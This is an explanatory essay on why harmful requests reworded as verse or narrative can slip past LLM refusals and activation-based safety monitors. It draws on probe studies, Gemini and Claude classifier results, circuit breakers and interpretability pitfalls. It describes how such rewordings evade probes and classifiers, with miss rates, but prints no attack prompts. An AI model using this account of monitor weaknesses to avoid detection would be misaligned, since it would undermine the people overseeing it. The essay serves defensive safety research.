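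*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still carry information about harm deep into an answer. The researchers inserted the fixed tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate as the answer grew longer. Activations at ordinary answer tokens or at an inserted line break gave a much weaker signal.

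The signal at these tokens may not measure only harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the fixed tokens after a request mainly reflect refusal, and the inserted tokens may recreate the position where the model learned to refuse. By then the text also includes part of a harmful answer, which is probably easier to recognise than a harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

### What a probe trained on plain requests learns

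Safety monitors based on activations can test whether a model represents harm independently of style. If it does, a probe trained on plainly worded requests should also detect harm in requests written in other styles. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may still represent harm in a direction that the probe did not learn.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation has one coordinate for harm and one for the blunt form of a request, and all the harmful training examples are at $(1, 3)$ and all the harmless ones at $(0, 0)$. The boundary with the widest gap uses the score

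$$\text{harm} + 3 \times \text{bluntness}$$

and flags anything above 5. It separates the training examples perfectly, with scores of 10 and 0. A harmful poem at $(1, 0)$ then scores 1, so the probe misses it, and a blunt harmless request at $(0, 3)$ scores 9, so the probe flags it. If we add both to the training data, the widest gap instead lies between harm 0 and harm 1, and bluntness no longer affects the result. The activations are the same in both cases. Only the examples have changed.

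*False Sense of Security* suggests that many published probes are in the first situation. The probes it tested lost most of their accuracy on new datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, usually scoring above 95%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

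When the researchers asked the same models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly. The models can therefore work out which requests are harmful, but the result does not show that they do this when answering a request, because the researchers' question asked for that judgment. The improvement that Zhao and colleagues got by adding a few examples to their harmful average is better evidence on whether the models make the judgment without being asked.

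### Harm signals that persist when refusal does not

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that harm stays detectable when wording changes. They trained a small non-linear probe at each layer of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and combined several layers into one detector. When they reframed harmful prompts to change the apparent situation or role, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. They conclude that the models often encode signals related to harm without acting on them. That would be a refusal failure, although they do not claim that the models use the signals their probes detect.

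The training data makes this conclusion less certain. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 short sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A probe could separate the two sets just by learning to recognise cosy domestic scenes. It would then flag harmful prompts in almost any wording, but also most other texts.

Results on a mixed collection of toxic and neutral texts suggest that this happened. The detector's accuracy was about 84% in all six models, but about 84% of the texts were toxic, so a detector that flagged every text would have been equally accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported precision and recall imply the following results per 1,000 texts.

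| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 836 | 8 |
| Neutral | 149 | 7 |

The same calculation for the other models gives false-alarm rates between 91% and 100%. The detector's AUC on these texts was between 0.60 and 0.78, so its scores contained some information about toxicity, but its threshold did not transfer to them. On three collections of harmful image-generation prompts, which were closer to the training data, the detector was at least 88% accurate and raised no false alarms. A small fall in detection after rewording is weak evidence of a stable harm signal if the detector flags nearly all unfamiliar text.

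Liu and colleagues also compared activations for original and reframed prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.7 to 0.8 in the early layers, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and fell below 0.6 in the last few. They attribute the fall to late layers overriding earlier safety signals. That is possible, but as with other late-layer differences, the fall may instead reflect the different answers the model is about to give.

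### Narrative rewordings in Gemini

Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash are more relevant to the question about verse, because they include harmful requests in a style absent from the probes' training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For one test set, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attack requests as narratives. An automated check then confirmed that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers, to guard against rewrites that had lost the original request.

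The table compares the probe the team selected for further study with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team asked to classify each prompt. The first five rows give the share of attacks each method missed, and the last three give the share of harmless prompts each method flagged.

| Input | Similar inputs in probe training? | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
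|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack requests | Yes | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Narrative rewordings | No | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Known evasion techniques | No | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts | No | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
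| Ordinary long prompts | No | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The selected probe missed five times as many attacks in narrative form as in plain form, so its detection of harm clearly depended on style. It still detected 57.5% of the narrative attacks, compared with the 6.7% of harmless security questions it flagged, so something it had learned from other requests evidently carried over. We can't tell how much of that was related to harm without testing the probe on harmless narratives about computer security. If it flagged many of those too, it would be responding to the subject rather than to harm.

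When asked to classify the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more than twice as many narratives as plain requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9% of the narratives. Each model does a full run on the text without using the probe, so the probe alone does not explain the misses. Some narratives may be ambiguous or mislabeled, as Kramár and colleagues suspect of part of their data.

Surprisingly, the selected probe missed fewer of the prompts that used known evasion techniques than of the plain attacks. Many of these techniques add unusual text, and the probe may have detected that. Good results on conspicuous evasions are therefore little evidence of how the probe would perform on verse, which can look like an ordinary poem.

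The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage has almost no effect. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 899,900 others score −1, the average is about −0.999. The selected probe instead computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5. This difference could also matter for a poem in which only one line contains the harmful request.

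A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more ordinary prompts. If 100 prompts in a million were plain attacks and the rest were ordinary, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they therefore counted a false alarm as ten times as serious as a missed attack. One of their other probes missed only 3.9% of the narratives but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

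The researchers used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. The language model checked about 8% of prompts, and the combined system made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. The findings informed monitors that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

Anthropic's monitors examine the answer while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe estimates at each token whether the exchange is harmful. Training averages these scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger a flag, and gives most weight to the positions with the highest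 harm scores.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get harmful answers. None of these people's earlier attempts had been used to train it. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate language model trained for the task and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate models did, and it did worse when it used fewer layers.

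These results show that a linear probe can work on unfamiliar jailbreak attempts if its training examples are varied enough. They are weaker evidence that the model represents harm in the *prompt* independently of style. If a poem gets a detailed answer in plain prose, the probe can detect harm in the answer even if the activations for the poem contain no sign of it. Some attempts also produce answers in metaphor or coded language, so Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers that assess the prompt and answer together.

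The deployed design combines the probe with a Haiku-based classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The paper compares this with the first version of the system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported as adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations. But the newer paper's version of that earlier system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so much of the improvement seems to come from recalibration or differences in traffic. The refusal rate may also be higher than the overall figure for chemists and biologists, whose requests are the most likely to resemble harmful ones.

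People testing the final system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without the probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000, so the difference is too small to show that the final system is safer. Its gain in efficiency is much clearer, since it needed about an eighth as much computation.

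### Training the activations themselves

A monitor leaves the model unchanged, but Cunningham and colleagues also mention two methods that fine-tune it using an objective based on its internal states: short-circuiting (better known as circuit breakers) and latent adversarial training. Both could in principle make the model's safety behavior depend less on wording, because they train on activations that many different texts might produce.

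Circuit breakers change the model's activations during harmful exchanges. If $h$ and $h'$ are corresponding activations in the original and trained models, the method lowers $\cos(h, h')$ towards zero for harmful examples and keeps the distance $\lVert h - h' \rVert$ small for harmless ones. The trained model should then lose the internal state it would need to continue a harmful answer, however that answer began. This addresses shallow safety training more directly than teaching the model another opening phrase. It will help with verse only if harmful poems, or the answers to them, produce activations similar enough to those from the training examples for the change to carry over.

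Latent adversarial training searches for a small change $\delta$ to an activation that makes the model behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}(h + \delta;\, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The training may cover styles nobody thought to write down, because the researcher does not have to find a text that produces the altered activation.

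A larger limit $\varepsilon$ protects against more rewordings of a harmful request, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. In the earlier example with three axes, the first verse version was 3.6 units from the plain harmful request, while the plain harmless request was only 2 units away. Training the model to refuse everything within 3.6 units would make it refuse the harmless request too. Lowering the refusal threshold causes the same problem. The verse version's projection was 0.4 and the harmless request's was 0.8, so if the threshold were low enough for the model to refuse the verse version, the model would also refuse the harmless request.

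If refusal depended only on the harmful-content axis, where both harmful versions score 2 and the harmless request scores 0, the model could refuse the harmful versions and still answer the harmless request. More varied training examples can make refusal depend more on harmful content, provided they include harmless requests in the same styles. If every poem in the safety data is harmful, the model can learn to refuse poems. A fall in unsafe answers could come from learning to recognize harmful content or from learning to refuse certain styles, so researchers would have to report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in styles that the training left out.

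## What the map analogy leaves out and what the measurements cannot show

Refusal rates on prompts in unfamiliar styles would show whether a safety method works. To explain why it works, researchers have to examine the model's activations again, but an explanation based on activations can be true but uninformative.

A model computes the probability of each next token from its activations. If it always writes the most likely token, so that chance plays no part, two prompts with identical activations throughout must get identical answers. We therefore know before measuring anything that two prompts with different answers differ somewhere in their activations. This means that "the poem activated a different region" does not by itself explain why the model answered the poem. The statement would be true if the model failed to recognise harm in verse, if it recognised the harm and answered anyway,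 or if its refusals depended on something unrelated to harm, such as whether the prompt had an odd number of tokens. It would also be true of two questions about ferns that differ only by a comma and get the same answer.

The statement starts to explain something when it names the component that changed and changing that component alone alters the answer. For example, a researcher might find that a poem's projection on the refusal direction at layer 15 is 3 units lower than its prose version's, that adding 3 units brings the refusal back, and that adding 3 units in a random direction does not. Each part of that claim could turn out to be false. Xu and colleagues came close to this standard when they restored refusals of affirmed questions by adding back the missing part of the activation.

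Most chat products sample words partly at random, so the activations determine only the probabilities. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.7, it refuses the same prompt in about seven runs out of ten, even though the activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time. So a poem that was answered and a poem that was refused may not differ in any way that matters for refusal.

### Points, paths and distances

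A prompt has many activations, so it has no single location, and there is no natural way to pair a poem's activations with those of its shorter prose version. Most studies use only the activation of one token at one layer. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) introduces a method that joins a prompt's activations from all layers into one long vector, partly because cosine similarity is sensitive to minor changes in formatting. For one token in Llama 3.1 8B, that vector would contain $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ numbers. This gives each prompt a single point, but the point exists only in the researcher's analysis, and no layer of the model takes it as input.

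The path in the analogy combines changes within one run with differences between separate runs. In Wired's text, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Icaro Lab says that under a poetic transformation "the model moves through this map, but not uniformly". A token's vector does change from layer to layer during a run, but the model processes the prose and verse versions of a prompt in separate runs. A model that receives a poem has never processed the prose version, so it takes no detour from the prose route.

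Later layers read the running total of what earlier layers have added, so the vector doesn't trigger a refusal by passing near a point on the map. A poem could have a low refusal projection at layer 12, gain 5 units by layer 20, and be refused.

Distances on the map depend on how we measure them. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) points out that activations in standard models get longer with depth, so ordinary distance grows even if two prompts become more alike in direction. Suppose the activations of two prompts have length 10 and are 60 degrees apart at an early layer. They are then 10 units from each other. If they have length 100 and are 20 degrees apart at a late layer, the distance is

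$$2 \times 100 \times \sin 10° \approx 35.$$

The distance between the prompts' vectors has grown, even though the angle between them has shrunk. The paper gives more weight to angles, which makes sense because each layer's components rescale the vector before they use it. But the toy example with three axes showed that neither measurement predicts refusal.

### Refusals that come from outside the model

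The map also shows only the model, but people usually use a product built around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1, which is generally available, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones for vetted users. Given the same text, both would compute the same activations, but only one might answer the user. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some harmless requests too.

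A filter can also change which model answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Claude Fable 5 automatically passed higher-risk requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so even the best possible map of Fable 5's activations would not explain any of the answers.

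Some filters read the model's activations, such as the probe that Cunningham and colleagues combined with a separate classifier, but whether they block a request depends on their threshold, not on the model's own refusal. Safety instructions in a system prompt, by contrast, affect the activations because the model processes them as text. Anthropic found that such instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

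The poetry study measured only the models' responses, so where a provider runs filters, a rise in unsafe answers could come from the model, from a filter that missed the poem, or from both. An explanation based on the model's own activations is best supported for open-weight models that researchers run themselves, without filters.

### The same meaning, and to whom

The puzzle began with the claim that a harmful request and its verse version mean the same thing. In the Wired text, Icaro Lab says people understand that a plain question and a poetic metaphor refer to the same dangerous object. Sorokoletova and colleagues go further, describing the pairs in their datasets as having "identical semantic intent".

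People who have just read the prose version have an advantage, though. Someone who has read the fern question will take a line about a green guest that has outgrown its cup as a question about repotting. Without the prose, the line could be about a plant, a visitor or nothing in particular, and it may not be a question. DeepSeek-R1 was given the prose when it wrote the poems, but Qwen3-14B answered them without it.

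Whether two prompts are equivalent has to be judged by a standard outside the model, which in practice means human judgment. If we defined equivalent prompts as those that get the same response, they could never get different responses, and there would be nothing to explain. If we defined them as those with the same activations, any restyling that changed a prompt's location in activation space would, by definition, also change its meaning.

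Even a small change in a prompt's form can change its content. Sorokoletova and colleagues added one poetic device at a time to prose prompts and removed one at a time from poems, using 30 pairs for each test. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers attributed all seven to word changes that the rhyme required. Such changes can make a request vaguer or milder, and a model may reasonably treat a milder request differently.

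Equivalence in meaning is probably better treated as a matter of degree. Readers could rate how closely each poem matches the meaning of its prose version, and researchers could then check whether refusal projection falls as much in the closest pairs as in the loosest. If it fell less in the closer pairs, much of the apparent effect of style would be due to changes in content.

### What a flat plot throws away

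Many studies show activations in a scatter plot, usually made with principal component analysis, which keeps the two or three perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest. Sorokoletova and colleagues' plot of their attention features keeps 79.41% of the variance in three dimensions, but that may not be most of the information.

The directions with the most variance need not be the ones that separate refused prompts from answered ones. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along each of two axes. Along a third axis, refused prompts are centred on 3 and answered prompts on −3, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A plot of the first two axes keeps $200/210$, or 95%, of the variance, but shows the two groups completely mixed. A threshold of zero on the third axis would classify about 99.9% of the prompts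 correctly.

The mixture of safe and unsafe cases in Sorokoletova and colleagues' plot is therefore weak evidence by itself. Their probes are better evidence because they used all 72 features and still predicted safety poorly.

Plots of this kind drop coordinates, which can bring two points closer together but never move them farther apart. Clusters that are clearly separated in the plot are therefore also separate in the full space, but the plot doesn't show what separates them. *False Sense of Security* describes how earlier plots with a clean gap between harmful and harmless prompts encouraged researchers to build the detectors that later failed on new datasets. In Xu and colleagues' matched prompts, the forms of a request were already separate at layer 1, long before refusal was readable.

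### Cosines that are high for everything

Cosine similarity has its own trap in the large component that activations often share, an effect that researchers call anisotropy. Take the vectors

$$a = (10, 1, 0), \qquad b = (10, 0, 1).$$

They share a component of 10, and their remaining parts have length 1 and are perpendicular. Their cosine is $100/101 \approx 0.99$. Without the shared component, the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the cosine is 0. If the individual parts have $r$ times the length of the shared part, the same calculation gives

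$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few coordinates in four small language models. The most extreme case was layer 11 of XLNet, where two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of it. When they removed the largest coordinate at XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones, so the pairs of words that looked most similar were mostly different from before.

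The researchers then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, but they correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. If newer models have such coordinates, the raw cosine similarity between a poem and its prose version could partly reflect layout, because poems tend to be longer and have more line breaks.

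Newer models also have this shared component. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of UniAR, which works with both text and images, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that $r$ is about 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2, for activations averaged over each type of token. By the formula above, unrelated tokens would then have a cosine of about 0.7.

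Liu and colleagues compared harmful prompts with reframed versions and found cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. If the baseline similarity between any two texts in that model is anything like UniAR's, the harmful prompts are hardly more similar to their reframed versions in those layers than to any other text.

The common remedy is to subtract the average activation before computing cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, after which the cosines matched human judgments of word similarity better. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects to that second step, arguing that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. This is true in principle, since rotated axes would describe the same activations. But if one coordinate can account for nearly the whole average cosine, the coordinates were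 evidently not arbitrary in the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested.

The choice of average matters more for verse. Suppose prose prompts have an average refusal projection of 10 and poems one of 7. Subtracting the overall average from every projection preserves the difference of 3. Subtracting each group's own average instead makes both group averages zero, which removes the effect the researcher was looking for.

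This problem affects refusal directions less, because subtracting one average from another cancels whatever the two sets share. The cosines between refusal directions still need a measured baseline. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) provides one for a different kind of vector, the updates that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream. On unrelated tokens, the cosines between these updates averaged almost exactly zero, but their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The updates cluster in about 500 to 800 of those dimensions, which makes them less likely to be close to perpendicular.

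If refusal directions cluster in a similar way, some cosines that look well above chance are less impressive. The cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2 is six times the chance value for random directions but only three times this measured value.

### What a probe adds by itself

A successful probe can mislead in two ways. It may have learned to do the task itself instead of reading an answer from the activations, or it may detect information that is in the activations but that the model hardly uses.

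Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for the first problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "fern" might always get tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Nothing in the model corresponds to the random tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as probe accuracy on parts of speech minus probe accuracy on the random tags.

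| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could fit almost any labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity could likewise change which layer looks best for reading harm.

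*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task as unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task memorises each word's tag.

A control can also test for one suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought will work. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position. A study comparing verse and prose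 could shuffle the safe and unsafe labels within each format, among texts of similar length. Any accuracy that remained after shuffling would come from format or length.

An untrained network is another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to predict emotions. The 2025 paper ran a similar test on BERT, a language model from 2018, using random parameters and 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on the activations still told positive from negative reviews better than chance. This can happen because even a random network gives different words different vectors. A harmfulness probe could pick up alarming words in the same way, so its score is stronger evidence if it is well above the score on an untrained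 copy of the model.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Robbani (2026) tested this in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. For 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, Robbani measured how much each pair of groups differed in real survey answers and how far apart their activations were in Mistral-7B. If the model contains a map of opinion, groups whose answers differ more should have activations that are farther apart. In the best cases, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was about 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

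This map had little effect on the model's answers. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their average error. A probe on a single attention head came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model did. Interventions had some effect on the output, but the clearest effect involved a type of group that the model had arranged rather poorly. This is one independent researcher's work, mainly on one model, and it studied opinions rather than refusals. But it shows that an accurate arrangement of points inside a model can have little influence on what the model writes.

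### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Interventions are supposed to solve this problem, but they can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and illustrated it with a tiny network. Its input is a number $x$, its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

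$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to the output through $h_3$. $h_1$ follows the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and replaces the activation's component along one direction with the component from a run on the input 5. If the direction is an equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the replacement adds 2 to each.

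| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, changed along $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, changed along the mixture | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both changes make the network behave as if the input were 5. The mixture works because $h_1$ carries the difference between the inputs and $h_2$ can change the output, although neither plays a part in the normal calculation. Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2. They argued that changes to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they did not reject the method.

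Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next step and checks whether the rest still works. When they applied it to $h_3$, which everyone agrees is the right answer, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a sound direction. They argued that the examples show how networks spread information over many values, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because interventions in the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time.

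The dispute is partly about terminology. Wu and colleagues' calculation undermines the test as a general filter, but the mixture in the table is still a wrong account of how the network normally copies its input. Simply checking whether $h_2$ ever varies without intervention would reveal this error.

The same check matters for refusal. Most refusal experiments change the residual stream, so they are less prone to this problem. But suppose a model refuses when either signal A or signal B is above 5, and a plain harmful request has 8 on A and 1 on B. Rewriting the request as a poem lowers A to 2, and the model answers. A researcher can restore the refusal by raising B to 8, although the poem never changed B. To show what the poem removed, the researcher also has to measure the drop in A without intervening.

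Removal tests can fail in the opposite way. If the plain request had 8 on both signals, the model would still refuse after losing either one, so each would look unnecessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such overlapping causes as common in neural networks and as a reason incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test. Overlapping causes may explain why Llama-2 still refuses under its default system prompt even without the refusal direction.

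### In defence of the map

The map analogy still explains refusal better than the idea many people would think of first, that a model checks requests against a list of forbidden words. An English word list would miss nearly every request in German. On a map, a translation can land close enough to the original to trigger refusal too, and Gemma does refuse almost as reliably in German as in English. The analogy also predicts, as a word list would not, that changing the activations can switch refusal on or off while the text stays the same. Experiments on many open-weight models confirm this.

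It also predicts gaps in coverage, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that safety examples in a given style protect best against harmful requests in the same style.

Spatial language also describes real structure in the activations. A LessWrong post, *scientists make sense of shapes in the minds of the models*, describes inputs whose activations form clouds shaped like cylinders or Swiss rolls when projected to three dimensions. Llama's representations of the weekdays lie in order around a circle. For Robbani's survey groups, neighbours in the model's representation partly match neighbours in real opinion.

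Icaro Lab's own wording was more careful than the short version suggests. In the Wired text, the lab describes a word as becoming "a vector with components along many directions" before it mentions alarms. "Specific regions" can be read as "far enough along certain directions", because the half of the space beyond a threshold is still a region, though a very large one with a flat edge. On that reading, the explanation becomes the hypothesis that verse lowers the refusal projection.

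The map analogy is most useful for introducing the subject and suggesting experiments, and much less useful for predicting which poem will get an answer or comparing models. Two models share no axes, so a shift of 5 units in one has no fixed counterpart in the other, and researchers can only compare how the shifts affect refusals. The analogy can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy, adding alarms in the empty districts instead of making refusal depend less on style.
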